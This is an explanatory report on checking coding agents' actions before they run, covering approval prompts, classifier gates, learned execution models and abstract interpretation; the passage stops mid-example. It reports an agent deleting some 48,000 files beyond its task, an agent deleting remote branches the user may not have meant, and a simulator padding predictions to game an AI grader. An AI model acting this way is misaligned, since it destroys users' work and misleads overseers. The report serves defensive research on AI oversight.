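# Checking a coding agent's actions by predicting their effects before they run

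## What a gate must predict before an action runs

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work on a real computer. Given a request, such as to fix a bug, the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has an answer or a finished change. A command can delete data, start another program or send a secret to a stranger. A pre-execution gate is a check on each proposed action before its effects become permanent. It allows the action, blocks it or escalates it, which means handing the decision to a person.

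The gate has to assess an action's effects before they are final, and usually before they exist. Engineers have two main ways to work out these effects from what is already on the machine. One is a learned execution model, a neural network that predicts what running code will produce. The other is static analysis, which derives properties of a program from its text without running it and can sometimes prove a limit on what the program does. The alternative to both is trial execution, which runs the action in an isolated copy of the workspace (the project's files and their surroundings) so that the result can be checked, then kept or discarded.

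### The agent loop and the place of the gate

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request and standing instructions. The model answers with either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model produces a message instead of a call, which may be after hundreds of calls.

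The most general tool is the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The Codex shell tool takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, and returns whatever the command printed. Bolin's example is `cat README.md`, which displays a file. A command that wipes the directory would have the same format. Harness designers could offer narrower tools, but Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* that models with good command-line skills worked effectively with the shell alone, at substantially lower cost than with purpose-built tools for files, search and the web.

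A gate checks a tool call before it runs. In the harness that Fan and colleagues built, a permission layer sorts each action into allow, ask or deny. Codex has two layers, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A sandbox limits what commands can access, by default blocking network access and writes outside the workspace, and an approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which file reads and edits inside the project run without review by the classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks shell commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent receives a refusal and the reason for it as the result of its tool call, and may look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. Wrongly blocking a command therefore usually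 leads to only one retry, which is far less harmful than allowing a command that destroys the project.

### Why people cannot approve everything

The simplest gate is a person who reads each command and clicks yes or no, and Claude Code worked this way by default. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of the prompts, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them, and these rates don't prove that users are careless.

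The later post describes a more telling experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its automatic mode, so the 13.6% may understate how often developers would refuse such a command on a real project. The decline over a session is consistent with approval becoming a habit.

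The number of prompts makes the habit hard to avoid. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Users respond by turning the prompts off or writing broad exceptions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`, which is close to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files and open network connections.

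Even a tireless reviewer would have trouble judging an action, because the prompt shows a command, and it is often hard to tell from a command what it will do.

### One command, two workspaces

`make` is a widely used build tool that reads a file in the workspace named Makefile, which lists commands under named targets. `make clean` runs the commands listed under the target `clean`. By convention, these delete compiled files so that the next build starts afresh, but a Makefile can list any commands there.

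*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example as the basis of its case for Caper, a gate that runs commands in a sandbox before judging them. A user asks the agent to remove the build artifacts and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one workspace, the `clean` target deletes `build/`, as expected. In the other, with the same request and an identical command, it deletes `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, where the version-control program Git keeps the project's history.

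A gate that receives only the request and the command must therefore make the same decision in both workspaces. If it allows the command, one user loses the source code and the history needed to restore it, and if it blocks the command, the other user cannot clean a build directory. A stricter gate or a more capable model does not help, because the input lacks the information that distinguishes the two cases. Since most `clean` targets are harmless, such a gate could allow them all and be right on average, but it would still allow the one that deletes the source code.

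Anthropic has run into the same problem with other commands. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, so it can destroy a day's work if the repository has any and does little otherwise. By August 2026, Anthropic was giving its classifier the repository's current status before such commands, and was checking before a `git push` whether the destination was public, private or trusted. Each of these fixes supplies the one fact about the workspace that matters for one family of commands. No single fact would be enough for `make`, because its effects depend on everything in the Makefile and on every program the Makefile starts.

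Scripts that the agent wrote itself are easier to check, because the classifier can find their contents among the agent's earlier tool calls, and Anthropic's instructions direct it to evaluate them. A Makefile that came with the repository is harder to check. In the design that Anthropic first described, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but no tool outputs, so that hostile text in a file cannot influence the verdict. As a result, the classifier doesn't receive the Makefile's contents even if the agent has just printed them.

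### The 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer reported a similar accident in a Reddit post that has since been deleted. The developer claimed that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had told the agent to fix copies of the files and leave the original working environment alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

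*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 Windows directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to. Of the 55,550 deletions in the script's log, 7,332 were in the old mirror, and the developer believes the rest were in the live project. The damage reached the `.git` folder, and there was no up-to-date remote copy. Antipov adds that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

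If the account is right, this case is harder than `make clean`. The agent had written the script, so a gate could have read every line, and a script that deletes the contents of the mirror appears to do what was requested. The danger came from 614 entries in the file system that the script did not mention. Some harnesses do guard against links. The one that Fan and colleagues built resolves each path in a file operation and rejects any that leaves the project, even through a symbolic link, a Unix link similar to a junction. But such a guard must be given a path before it can resolve it, and a recursive deletion inside a script finds its paths only as it runs.

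### States, effects and errors

Let *s* be the state in which an action *a* would run: the files and links in the workspace, the environment variables, the installed programs, the accessible credentials, and any remote service that might respond. E(s,a) is the set of the action's true effects, meaning the changes and disclosures it causes, such as deleting a file, starting a process, reading a secret or sending data. If the outcome can vary with timing, chance or a server's reply, E(s,a) includes the effects of every possible run of *a* from *s*.

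The policy P is the set of effects that the task permits. An action *a* is harmless in state *s* if every effect in E(s,a) is permitted, written E(s,a) ⊆ P, and harmful otherwise. In the running example, *a* and P are the same in both workspaces, but the difference in *s* means that E(s,a) includes an effect outside P in one of them.

The gate is a function G(s,a) with three possible values. Harmful is the positive class throughout, so a "negative" is an action the gate treats as safe.

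| Decision G(s,a) | Action is harmful | Action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | False negative | Correct |
| Block | Correct | False block |
| Escalate | A person decides | A person decides |

The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate allows, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. These rates have different denominators, and overall accuracy can be high even when one of them is very bad. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a gate that allows everything is right 99.9% of the time but has a false-negative rate of 100%. The false-negative rate is hard to estimate because real harmful actions are scarce.

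A gate is sound, under stated assumptions, if for every state and action that satisfy them, G(s,a) = allow implies E(s,a) ⊆ P. This is a stronger property than a low miss rate. Because it covers every case, it requires a proof, and a thousand tests without a miss do not establish it. The proof applies only when its assumptions hold, which might include that `rm` is the standard deletion program, or that nobody edits the Makefile between the check and the run. A gate that blocks every action is sound, so soundness is useful only if the false-block rate is also tolerable. Gates that consist of a language model are not claimed to be sound. Trębacz and colleagues write that they do not expect systems of their reviewer's class to provide deterministic guarantees.

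The definitions leave out why the agent proposed the action, so E(s,a) is the same whatever the reason. Anthropic lists four possible reasons for a dangerous action: too much initiative, an honest mistake about how far the effects reach, instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, and a model pursuing a goal of its own.

They also treat the policy P as known, but it is usually a sentence from a busy person. One user in Anthropic's incident log asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent began deleting branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier correctly identified the dangerous effect but misjudged whether the user's words authorized it. A perfect forecast of effects would not have caught those misses. Likewise, a proof of soundness applies only to the written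 policy, which may not be the one the user had in mind.

### Three kinds of evidence about effects

A gate has no access to E(s,a) before the action runs, so it must use a substitute. The gate's guarantees depend on how that substitute relates to E(s,a).

A learned predictor is a network that estimates a command's effects from the command and as much of the workspace as its input allows. Given the destructive Makefile, a good model would very probably predict the loss of `src/`. But the estimate may omit a real effect or include an impossible one, so a true effect may fall outside P even when every predicted effect is inside it. A predictor that treated the 614 junctions as ordinary folders, as the agent's script apparently did, would have predicted that only the mirror would be deleted.

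A static bound is a set B(s,a) that over-approximates E(s,a), meaning it contains all of E(s,a) and possibly more. Abstract interpretation, the main theory behind such bounds, computes them by running a program on sets of possible values instead of single values. If B(s,a) ⊆ P, then E(s,a) ⊆ B(s,a) ⊆ P, and the gate can safely allow the action. This argument is enough for soundness, but the first inclusion is hard to establish. If B(s,a) is not contained in P, the bound doesn't settle whether the action is safe. Suppose the `clean` target deletes whatever directory a variable names, and the analysis cannot determine the variable's value. The bound must then include the deletion of any directory, so the gate has to block or escalate a command that may well be harmless.

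A trial run produces an action's actual effects in a copy. Nobody has to interpret the Makefile, because `make` does, and comparing the files before and after shows that `src/` is missing. However, one run shows only one member of the set that E(s,a) describes. A program may behave differently the next time or when it detects a sandbox, so if the gate runs the action again outside the copy instead of keeping the result it inspected, the second run may not match the first. Some effects also escape the copy. Restoring a snapshot does not recall a network request, so Wu and colleagues cut off the sandbox's outbound network and record the attempted connections instead.

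## How learned models predict the result of running code

Developers build a learned execution model by running many programs, recording what happens at each step and training a language model to continue these records. The trained model can then predict the record for a new program without running it. Researchers also call it a world model, a term from work on robots and games, where the world is whatever responds to an agent's actions.

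### Predicting the next state

Each training example consists of a state *s*, an action *a* and the state *s′* that followed when the action ran. The network assigns *s′* a probability p(s′ | s, a), and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, −log p(s′ | s, a). The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and rises as the probability falls. Because the network predicts a state as a series of tokens, chunks of text that are often a few characters long, the loss is a sum with one term per token. Mispredicting a token in a timestamp can therefore add as much to the loss as mispredicting one in the name of a deleted directory.

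*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) used this objective to train the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (CWM). The team collected Python functions from online sources, generated inputs for them and recorded the local variables after each line, which produced more than 120 million traced functions. They also added traces of competition programs and of the test suites of real software projects.

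The following function joins two pieces of text into a path and deletes the directory at that path. The standard Python call `shutil.rmtree` deletes a directory and everything in it.

```python
def clean(root):
    path = root + "/build"
    shutil.rmtree(path)
    return path
```

The slightly simplified trace below shows a call to `clean("/work")` in CWM's format. Two dots mean that a value has not changed since the previous step.

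| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| call `clean("/work")` | `{"root": "/work"}` |
| `path = root + "/build"` | `{"root": "..", "path": "/work/build"}` |
| `shutil.rmtree(path)` | `{"root": "..", "path": ".."}` |
| `return path` | returns `"/work/build"` |

The third row matters most for a gate. The code has just deleted the directory, but no local variable has changed, so the recorded state is the same as before. Meta's team acknowledges that its function traces "disregard global variables and external side effects". A model could therefore predict every state in the table correctly without representing the deletion.

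CWM was also trained on data closer to a gate's task. The team had a software agent work on about 3,150 code repositories inside containers (isolated environments that package a program with what it needs to run) and kept 3 million records of its commands, its edits and the responses. CWM learned to predict both the agent's actions and the responses. However, the only state these records include is what the commands printed.

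### Where the traces go wrong

CRUXEval is a collection of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. In its output-prediction test, CruxEval-O, a model receives a function and an input and must predict the result. Meta reports a score of 94.3% for CWM, but *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) reports 85.0%. The gap may be because Rahmani limited each answer to 8,000 tokens, while Meta's figure appears to be for the final model with room to reason at length. In Rahmani's test, CWM gave a wrong answer in 14.2% of the 800 cases and ran out of tokens in 0.8%.

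Strings (pieces of text) made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong ones. To test whether the program structure or the data type caused the errors, Rahmani nested simple functions, so that each result became the next function's input, and kept this structure fixed while changing the data type. With five functions nested, CWM made no mistakes on numbers, lists, dictionaries or four other types. On strings, its accuracy was 75% with two functions nested, 58% with three, 39% with four and 25% with five.

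The perfect scores come from only ten samples per type, and a score of ten out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy of about 75%. Still, all 70 answers across these types were correct, which makes the contrast with strings hard to dismiss. Accuracy on strings also falls faster than it would if errors simply accumulated. Rahmani used only string functions that CWM usually predicted correctly on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. At that rate, five independent steps would all succeed about 79% of the time, which is three times the observed rate.

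Rahmani attributes the errors to tokenization. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, can divide the same characters differently depending on their neighbours. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't occur in `a-.-.b`, where the tokenizer groups the characters differently. A model that has to split the string at `-.` therefore has no matching token to find. Each operation on a string can rearrange the tokens again, which would explain why the errors multiply. The evidence for this is indirect, but Rahmani tested a rival explanation, that nested expressions hide intermediate values from the model. Rewriting the failed programs so that these values appeared in the trace raised the string scores by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

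The weakness matters for a gate because commands and paths are strings. The effect of `rm -rf "$ROOT/$NAME"` depends on how the shell joins two pieces of text. If `NAME` is empty, the command deletes the whole of `ROOT`. Tests on Python functions don't establish an error rate for shell commands, but joining text is the kind of operation on which CWM did worst.

Length is a second cause of failure. CWM writes a state after every line, so a loop that runs a thousand times needs at least a thousand states. Truncated traces were rare on CruxEval-O and accounted for 4.1% of cases on HumanEval, another set of short programs, but real scripts can run far longer. The script in the September 2026 report of a deleted project logged 55,550 deletions. CWM can handle about 131,000 tokens at once, or fewer than three per deletion.

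The third problem is that CWM must write both the next line to execute and the state after it, and it sometimes writes a line that is not in the program. Rahmani tested this with programs that shuffle the values of five variables over 8 to 128 steps. Accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 steps, usually because CWM wrote a command that was not in the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani inserted the correct command at each step and left only the state to predict, accuracy was still 90% at 128 steps. A gate could supply the commands in the same way for code that runs straight from top to bottom, but where the code branches, the next command depends on values that the model has predicted.

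### Newer models and longer programs

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) reports results for general-purpose models newer than CWM, which dates from 2025. It uses 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, with tools and code execution switched off. Each program has a shorter and a longer run, and for the longer run the models must also give the values of selected variables at a point inside a loop and just after it. The best of the seven settings was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol with high reasoning effort.

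| Prediction task | gpt-5.6-sol, high reasoning | gpt-5.6-sol, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables inside the loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

The final output is the easiest thing to predict, and the intermediate state is much harder. This is a problem for a gate because a program causes its effects as it runs and may print little at the end. The longer inputs also changed which branches ran and what values appeared, so length alone may not account for the drop. The reasoning behind the column with the higher figures may be too slow for a gate that must answer within a second or two, hundreds of times in a session.

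Some code was too hard for all the models. On 30 inputs to one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, the best setting got 6 of 120 questions right and the other six got none right.

Predicting what code will do and fixing code are also partly separate skills. The same paper describes a Meta experiment in which adding Python traces to the training of an 8-billion-parameter model raised its CRUXEval output score from 44.6% to 73.9%. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. An agent's success at fixing code is therefore weak evidence that it can predict what the code will do.

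Bogomolov and Zharov (2026) argue in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* that existing benchmarks mostly cover control flow, the order in which a program's instructions run. Using SWE-bench Verified, they tested how well models predict test results, error types, memory use and running time, and found that every model's performance was modest and brittle. They did not test predictions of deleted files or network connections, the effects most important for a gate to predict.

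### From functions to terminals

A shell command acts on a whole machine, so a useful predictor must represent more of the machine's state than a list of variables. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended next-state prediction to seven kinds of environment, including Linux terminals and the file and shell tools that software agents use. Its two models, from Alibaba's Qwen team, have 35 billion and 397 billion parameters.

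Here the model predicts an observation, the text that the environment returns. Let *c* be a description of the starting conditions, *h* the history of earlier commands and outputs, and *a* the next command. The model computes ô = f(c, h, a), and training pushes ô towards the real terminal's output *o*. The description *c* may list the operating system, the installed packages and the working directory. The formula uses *c* and *h* in place of the true state *s*. If the command is `make` and neither *c* nor *h* contains the Makefile, the model can only produce output that would suit a likely Makefile. In one example from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the agent compiles a C project with `make`, and the model produces the compiler's messages, including warnings and the final linking step.

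Zuo and colleagues trained the model in three stages on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The model first learned to continue the records, then to reason before predicting, and finally to produce predictions that score well. In the first stage, they gave little weight to turns whose output mostly repeats the command, because the model learns little from them. They used only 5% of the tokens in the most repetitive group. This matters for a gate because a deletion that prints nothing beyond the echoed command could easily fall into that group, although its effect on the disk may be large.

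In the final stage, a second language model graded the predictions. The predictions began to include phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised their grades without making them more accurate. The team responded by making the grading stricter and basing a tenth of the reward on exact checks. A predictor that kept this habit would predict success for some actions that go wrong, and a gate that relied on it could let them through.

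### What the AgentWorldBench scores mean

To compare such models, the Qwen team built AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 predictions to make. Capable agents worked through established benchmarks in real environments, and the team kept the true output of each selected step. A judge, GPT-5.2, compares every prediction with that output and gives it 1 to 5 points on each of five dimensions:

- Format is whether the output has the right layout, such as a correct shell prompt.
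- Factuality is whether the stated facts are correct, such as file contents and results.
- Consistency is agreement with earlier steps.
- Realism is similarity to the way the real environment behaves.
- Quality is completeness without padding.

The benchmark averages the five marks and rescales the average to 0–100. A well-formatted, believable output can earn a good part of the marks even if its facts are wrong, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the predictions were correct.

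| Model | Terminal | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 57.73 | 68.49 |
| The same base model without this training | 55.30 | 64.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.18 | 64.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.69 | 66.29 |

Across all seven environments, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld averaged 58.71, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25, but Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training as a simulator, did better on terminals. Factuality was the weakest of the five dimensions under all three judge models the team tried. During the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld's final training stage, its factuality score rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5 but was still its lowest. A gate depends most on factuality, because a forecast with a perfect shell prompt and the wrong directory name is useless to it.

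The team also ran a smaller set of tests with right and wrong answers, whose results are easier to interpret. In one group, the predicted output has to reflect a change made by an earlier command. On terminals, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld passed 51.2% of these tests, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 56.1%. Predicting that an invalid command would fail was easier. Qwen-AgentWorld passed 77.7% of those tests and GPT-5.4 passed 88.7%.

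### Leaving less to prediction

A system can avoid inventing file contents by reading the real files instead of predicting them. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's actions into two groups. Listing a directory, searching a file and editing code take little compute, so an ordinary program does them on a real copy of the repository. A learned model handles only commands that execute the project's code, and it predicts their normal output, error messages and exit code, a number that signals success or failure. The first reason the paper gives for this division is reliability, because a model might hallucinate files and badly mislead the agent.

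SWE-World trains agents on predicted feedback so that they don't need a container for every project. This training raised one 32-billion-parameter model from 6.2% to 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The predictions are therefore good enough to learn from, but a gate has to be right about a particular command, which is a higher standard. The predictor's input also includes the correct fix for the bug and another model's analysis of it, which no gate would have. Its forecast has no field for changes to files, so if a Python script silently deleted `src/`, a prediction of empty output and an exit code of zero would count as fully correct.

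*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) addresses that gap. Its example is a command that deletes `report.txt` and prints nothing useful. An attempt to read the file many steps later should produce an error, but a model that only rereads the earlier outputs may find no trace of the deletion. In the paper's system, Trace2Env, a general-purpose model predicts each action's output and a list of changes to the state. Ordinary code checks the proposed changes against a set of rules and stores the accepted ones for later steps. The model can also consult a "worldbook", a reference file that the system compiles from records of earlier sessions.

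With gpt-5.6-sol as the underlying model, Trace2Env scored 65.42 on the terminal part of AgentWorldBench and 70.59 on the software part, above every result in the Qwen team's comparison. A version with a larger worldbook reached 66.42 on terminals. With a plain prompt, gpt-5.6-sol scored 55.76 on terminals and 65.87 on software, so most of the improvement came from the added records and bookkeeping. Another general-purpose model, deepseek-v4.1-flash, scored 60.65 on terminals with only a plain prompt, beating the specially trained Qwen-AgentWorld.

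Long and colleagues then tested whether success in a simulated environment carries over to the real one, using ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. When a plainly prompted model simulated the game, an agent completed 97% of its tasks. When the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game, 3% succeeded, although the agent managed 93% when it played the real game from the start. In one case the simulator had accepted a `put` command that the game does not support, and all its later output was consistent with an object being somewhere it had never been. With Trace2Env, the agent completed 88% of its tasks in simulation and 85% on replay. A household game differs greatly from a software project, so the percentages may not transfer. But the results show that a forecast can be coherent over many steps and still be false from the first one, which makes coherence a poor sign of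 accuracy.

Trace2Env never inspects the environment it simulates, because its designers assume the original is unavailable. A gate, however, can inspect the user's workspace. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can make up to six read-only queries to the real environment, and run small calculations on what it finds, before predicting an action's result. For `make clean`, it could open the Makefile to see whether the target deletes `build/` or `src/`.

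A predictor that reads step by step can need far fewer reads than one that collects all its context beforehand. Suppose the decisive fact lies at the end of a chain of D lookups, each revealing which of K items to read next. Li and colleagues prove that a predictor that chooses each read after seeing the previous result needs at most D + 1 reads, while one that must choose all its reads in advance needs a number proportional to K^D to be equally reliable. For example, if a Makefile includes a second file, which calls a script, which takes a directory name from a settings file, then D is 3. With ten candidates at each stage, the first predictor needs at most 4 reads and the second needs a number approaching 1,000.

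In the experiments, an agent used the predictions to choose among several possible actions. The step-by-step method beat prediction from a single prompt by an average of 40.07 percentage points in task success, and the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld by 12.36 points. The tasks involved customer service, everyday apps and office software, so the results don't show how well the method works on shell commands. The same model proposed the actions and predicted their effects, so its predictions could share the mistakes in its proposals. The model also might not make the right query. For example, to foresee the loss of the 48,000 files, it would have had to check the mirror for junctions.

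### Why these scores do not measure safety

Most of these systems exist to train agents, and a believable environment is often as useful for that as a real one. Zuo and colleagues trained search agents in wholly fictional worlds, with invented web pages and facts, and the agents became better at searching the real web. For a gate, however, the predicted workspace has to match the user's.

The grading rules in AgentWorldBench reflect this difference. The instructions for its terminal judge state that the model has no access to the real environment, so it can only infer what existed before the session. For files that the session has not displayed, the judge is to check format and plausibility and not to penalize "different but reasonable values". This is fair to a simulator, which cannot predict the contents of a file it has never received. But the Makefile in the `make clean` example is destructive,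 and `make` normally prints each command it runs, so the true output would show the deletion of `src/` and `.git/`. A prediction that shows the deletion of `build/` is different but reasonable, so it could earn high marks under these instructions.

Averages hide the problem further because the test material comes from capable agents doing ordinary benchmark tasks. Rare errors barely change the benchmark score, just as they barely change overall accuracy. A model that scored zero on one command in a thousand would lose at most 0.1 points out of 100, less than a quarter of the gap between Qwen-AgentWorld and GPT-5.4. Guardrails built on such predictions therefore need separate tests, with enough harmful actions to measure how many the guardrails miss.

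Even a perfect score on predicting outputs would not show that a model can predict all of a command's effects. If the variable `OUT` holds `build` in one workspace and `src` in another, `rm -rf "$OUT"` prints nothing in either. A model that predicts an empty response is right both times, because the observation *o* is the same even though the effects E(s,a) differ. An empty response is also the correct prediction for a script that uploads a password file in the background without printing anything. A later `ls` might reveal a missing directory, and a model does earn consistency marks for predicting that output correctly, but a gate has to decide before the deletion. To test a predictor for use in a gate, researchers would have to compare its list of expected changes with the files and network connections recorded in a real run.

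## How abstract interpretation proves bounds on what a program can do

Abstract interpretation computes a description that covers every possible run of a program, though it is usually less exact than a learned predictor's description of one likely run. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) set out the theory as a unified account of program analyses that had seemed unrelated.

The rule of signs works in a similar way. A negative number times a positive one is negative, so we know that −1515 × 17 is negative without multiplying. But a negative plus a positive can be negative, zero or positive, so from the signs alone, the only safe answer for −1515 + 17 is "any sign". An analysis of a program can likewise produce a bound that is certainly true but too loose to be useful.

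### Sets of states and their descriptions

The theory starts from an exact account of a program's behaviour, its concrete semantics. A state consists of the current position in the program and the values of all its variables. Let I be the set of states in which the program can start, and for any set of states X, let F(X) be the set of states that one further step can produce. The reachable states are then

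R = I ∪ F(I) ∪ F(F(I)) ∪ …

R is also the smallest set for which R = I ∪ F(R). It is a fixed point, so taking another step adds nothing new. If each state includes a log of the files deleted, programs started and data sent so far, the logs in R contain every effect in E(s,a). However, R may be infinite, or finite but too large to list.

An abstract domain replaces sets of possible values with short descriptions. For a whole-number variable, the description might be an interval, such as [0, 3] for the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The descriptions have an order, written ⊑. For example, [0, 3] ⊑ [0, 10] because every value in [0, 3] is also in [0, 10]. Any two descriptions have a join, the most precise description that covers both, and a meet, the loosest one that lies within both. An ordered collection with these two operations is a lattice. Joins often lose precision. If a variable lies in [0, 3]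 after one branch of a program and in [8, 9] after the other, the join is [0, 9], which includes 4 to 7 although no run produces them.

Two functions connect the descriptions to the sets. The concretization function γ turns a description into the full set it stands for, and the abstraction function α turns a set into its most precise description. For example, α({1, 5}) = [1, 5] and γ([1, 5]) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The functions form a Galois connection if, for every set X and every description z,

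α(X) ⊑ z exactly when X ⊆ γ(z).

It follows that X ⊆ γ(α(X)), so translating a set into a description and back may add values but never loses one. In some useful domains, not every set has a most precise description, so designers use γ alone. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) does this and notes that nobody needs to implement γ, because it is used only in the proof.

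Each operation in the programming language also needs an abstract counterpart, F#, that works on descriptions. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, state the condition that it must meet:

F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z)) for every description z.

The new description must cover every result of running the real step on a state that z covers. For the statement `x = x + 1`, the abstract step turns [0, 3] into [1, 4], which is exact.

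Some other steps give a range wider than the true one. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of replacing X with X − 0.2·X when X is between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 0.2] = [−0.2, 1], while the true range is [0, 0.8], because it ignores that both occurrences of X have the same value. The result is still sound, because [−0.2, 1] contains the true range, but it could cause a false alarm if a negative value were an error.

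### Why the bound holds

Suppose a description z covers all the starting states, so that I ⊆ γ(z), and an abstract step from z leads to nothing outside it, so that F#(z) ⊑ z. The soundness theorem states that z then covers every reachable state:

R ⊆ γ(z).

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. After zero steps, the program is in a state in I, and z covers all of those states. Suppose z covers every state the program can reach after *n* steps. Then the states after *n* + 1 steps lie in F(γ(z)). The condition on abstract steps gives F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z)), and since F#(z) ⊑ z, γ(F#(z)) ⊆ γ(z). So z also covers the states after *n* + 1 steps, and by induction it covers the states after any number of steps.

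If γ(z) contains no state whose log breaks the policy, the action is safe. This holds however the analyser found z, provided every abstract step is correct. A single wrong rule for a library function can invalidate the proof for any program that calls it.

### Loops and widening

The analyser can handle a program without loops in one pass through its lines. For a loop, it needs a description that stays valid however many times the loop runs. The script below deletes files one at a time and keeps count.

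```python
count = 0
while count < 100:
    delete_one_file()
    count = count + 1
```

When the analyser first reaches the `while` line, `count` is in [0, 0]. After one pass through the loop, `count` is 1, and the join of [0, 0] and [1, 1] is [0, 1]. The next two passes give [0, 2] and [0, 3]. The analyser would need a hundred passes to reach a stable interval, and for a loop with no limit it would never finish.

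Widening forces the sequence to end by combining the old and new descriptions into one that covers both, in a way that guarantees a stable description after finitely many rounds. The simplest version for intervals moves any bound that is still growing to infinity. Here the upper bound has grown from 0 to 1, so the analyser widens the range to [0, ∞). It then applies the loop once more to check that this range is stable. The test `count < 100` cuts the range to [0, 99], adding 1 gives [1, 100], and joining that with the starting value gives [0, 100]. This lies within [0, ∞), so the range is stable and the soundness theorem applies.

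The check also produces a tighter range, [0, 100], which a follow-up operation called narrowing keeps. This range is stable too, so the analyser has proved in a few rounds, instead of a hundred, that the script never counts more than 100 deletions.

Cousot and Cousot's 1977 paper includes finite approximation methods of this kind and shows that they are consistent with the rest of the theory. The choice of widening affects only precision and speed, as long as the result covers both inputs. Blanchet and colleagues, for instance, move a growing bound to the next threshold in a list instead of straight to infinity. If the list includes 100, the first widening in this example gives [0, 100].

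### A script that deletes a directory

To bound what a program can delete, the analysis needs a domain of paths. Suppose the task is to clear out scratch data, and the policy allows the agent to delete only `/work/tmp` and its contents. The agent proposes a script that reads a directory name from a file and deletes that directory's `data` subdirectory.

```python
base = open("target.txt").read().strip()
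path = base + "/data"
shutil.rmtree(path)
```

Another program may rewrite `target.txt` at any moment, so the analyser cannot rely on its current contents. The following domain has three kinds of description, each covering the places on the disk that the operating system could reach by following a path.

| Description | What it covers |
|---|---|
| exact(p) | the single location p |
| under(q) | the directory q and everything beneath it |
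| any | every location on the disk |

The domain also needs an empty description for lines that no run reaches. Descriptions are ordered from more to less specific, so exact(/work/tmp/a) ⊑ under(/work/tmp) ⊑ under(/work) ⊑ any. The join of two locations is the deepest directory that contains both, so exact(/work/tmp/a) and exact(/work/tmp/b) join to under(/work/tmp). The analysis does not need widening, because a join can only move up the directory tree and every location has finitely many directories above it.

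The file the script reads may contain any text, so the analysis gives `base` the value any. Appending `/data` to an unknown path gives another unknown path, so `path` is any too. The last line could therefore delete something at any location. The bound B(s,a) includes the deletion of `/srv/data`, which the policy forbids, so the gate must block or escalate.

If `target.txt` contains `/work/tmp/run7` when the script runs, the deletion is harmless, so blocking it is a false block. A more precise domain would not help, since nothing in the program limits what the file may contain. A gate that could lock the file, read it and resolve the path could start its analysis from exact(/work/tmp/run7/data) and allow the script.

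The agent might respond to the refusal by adding a check.

```python
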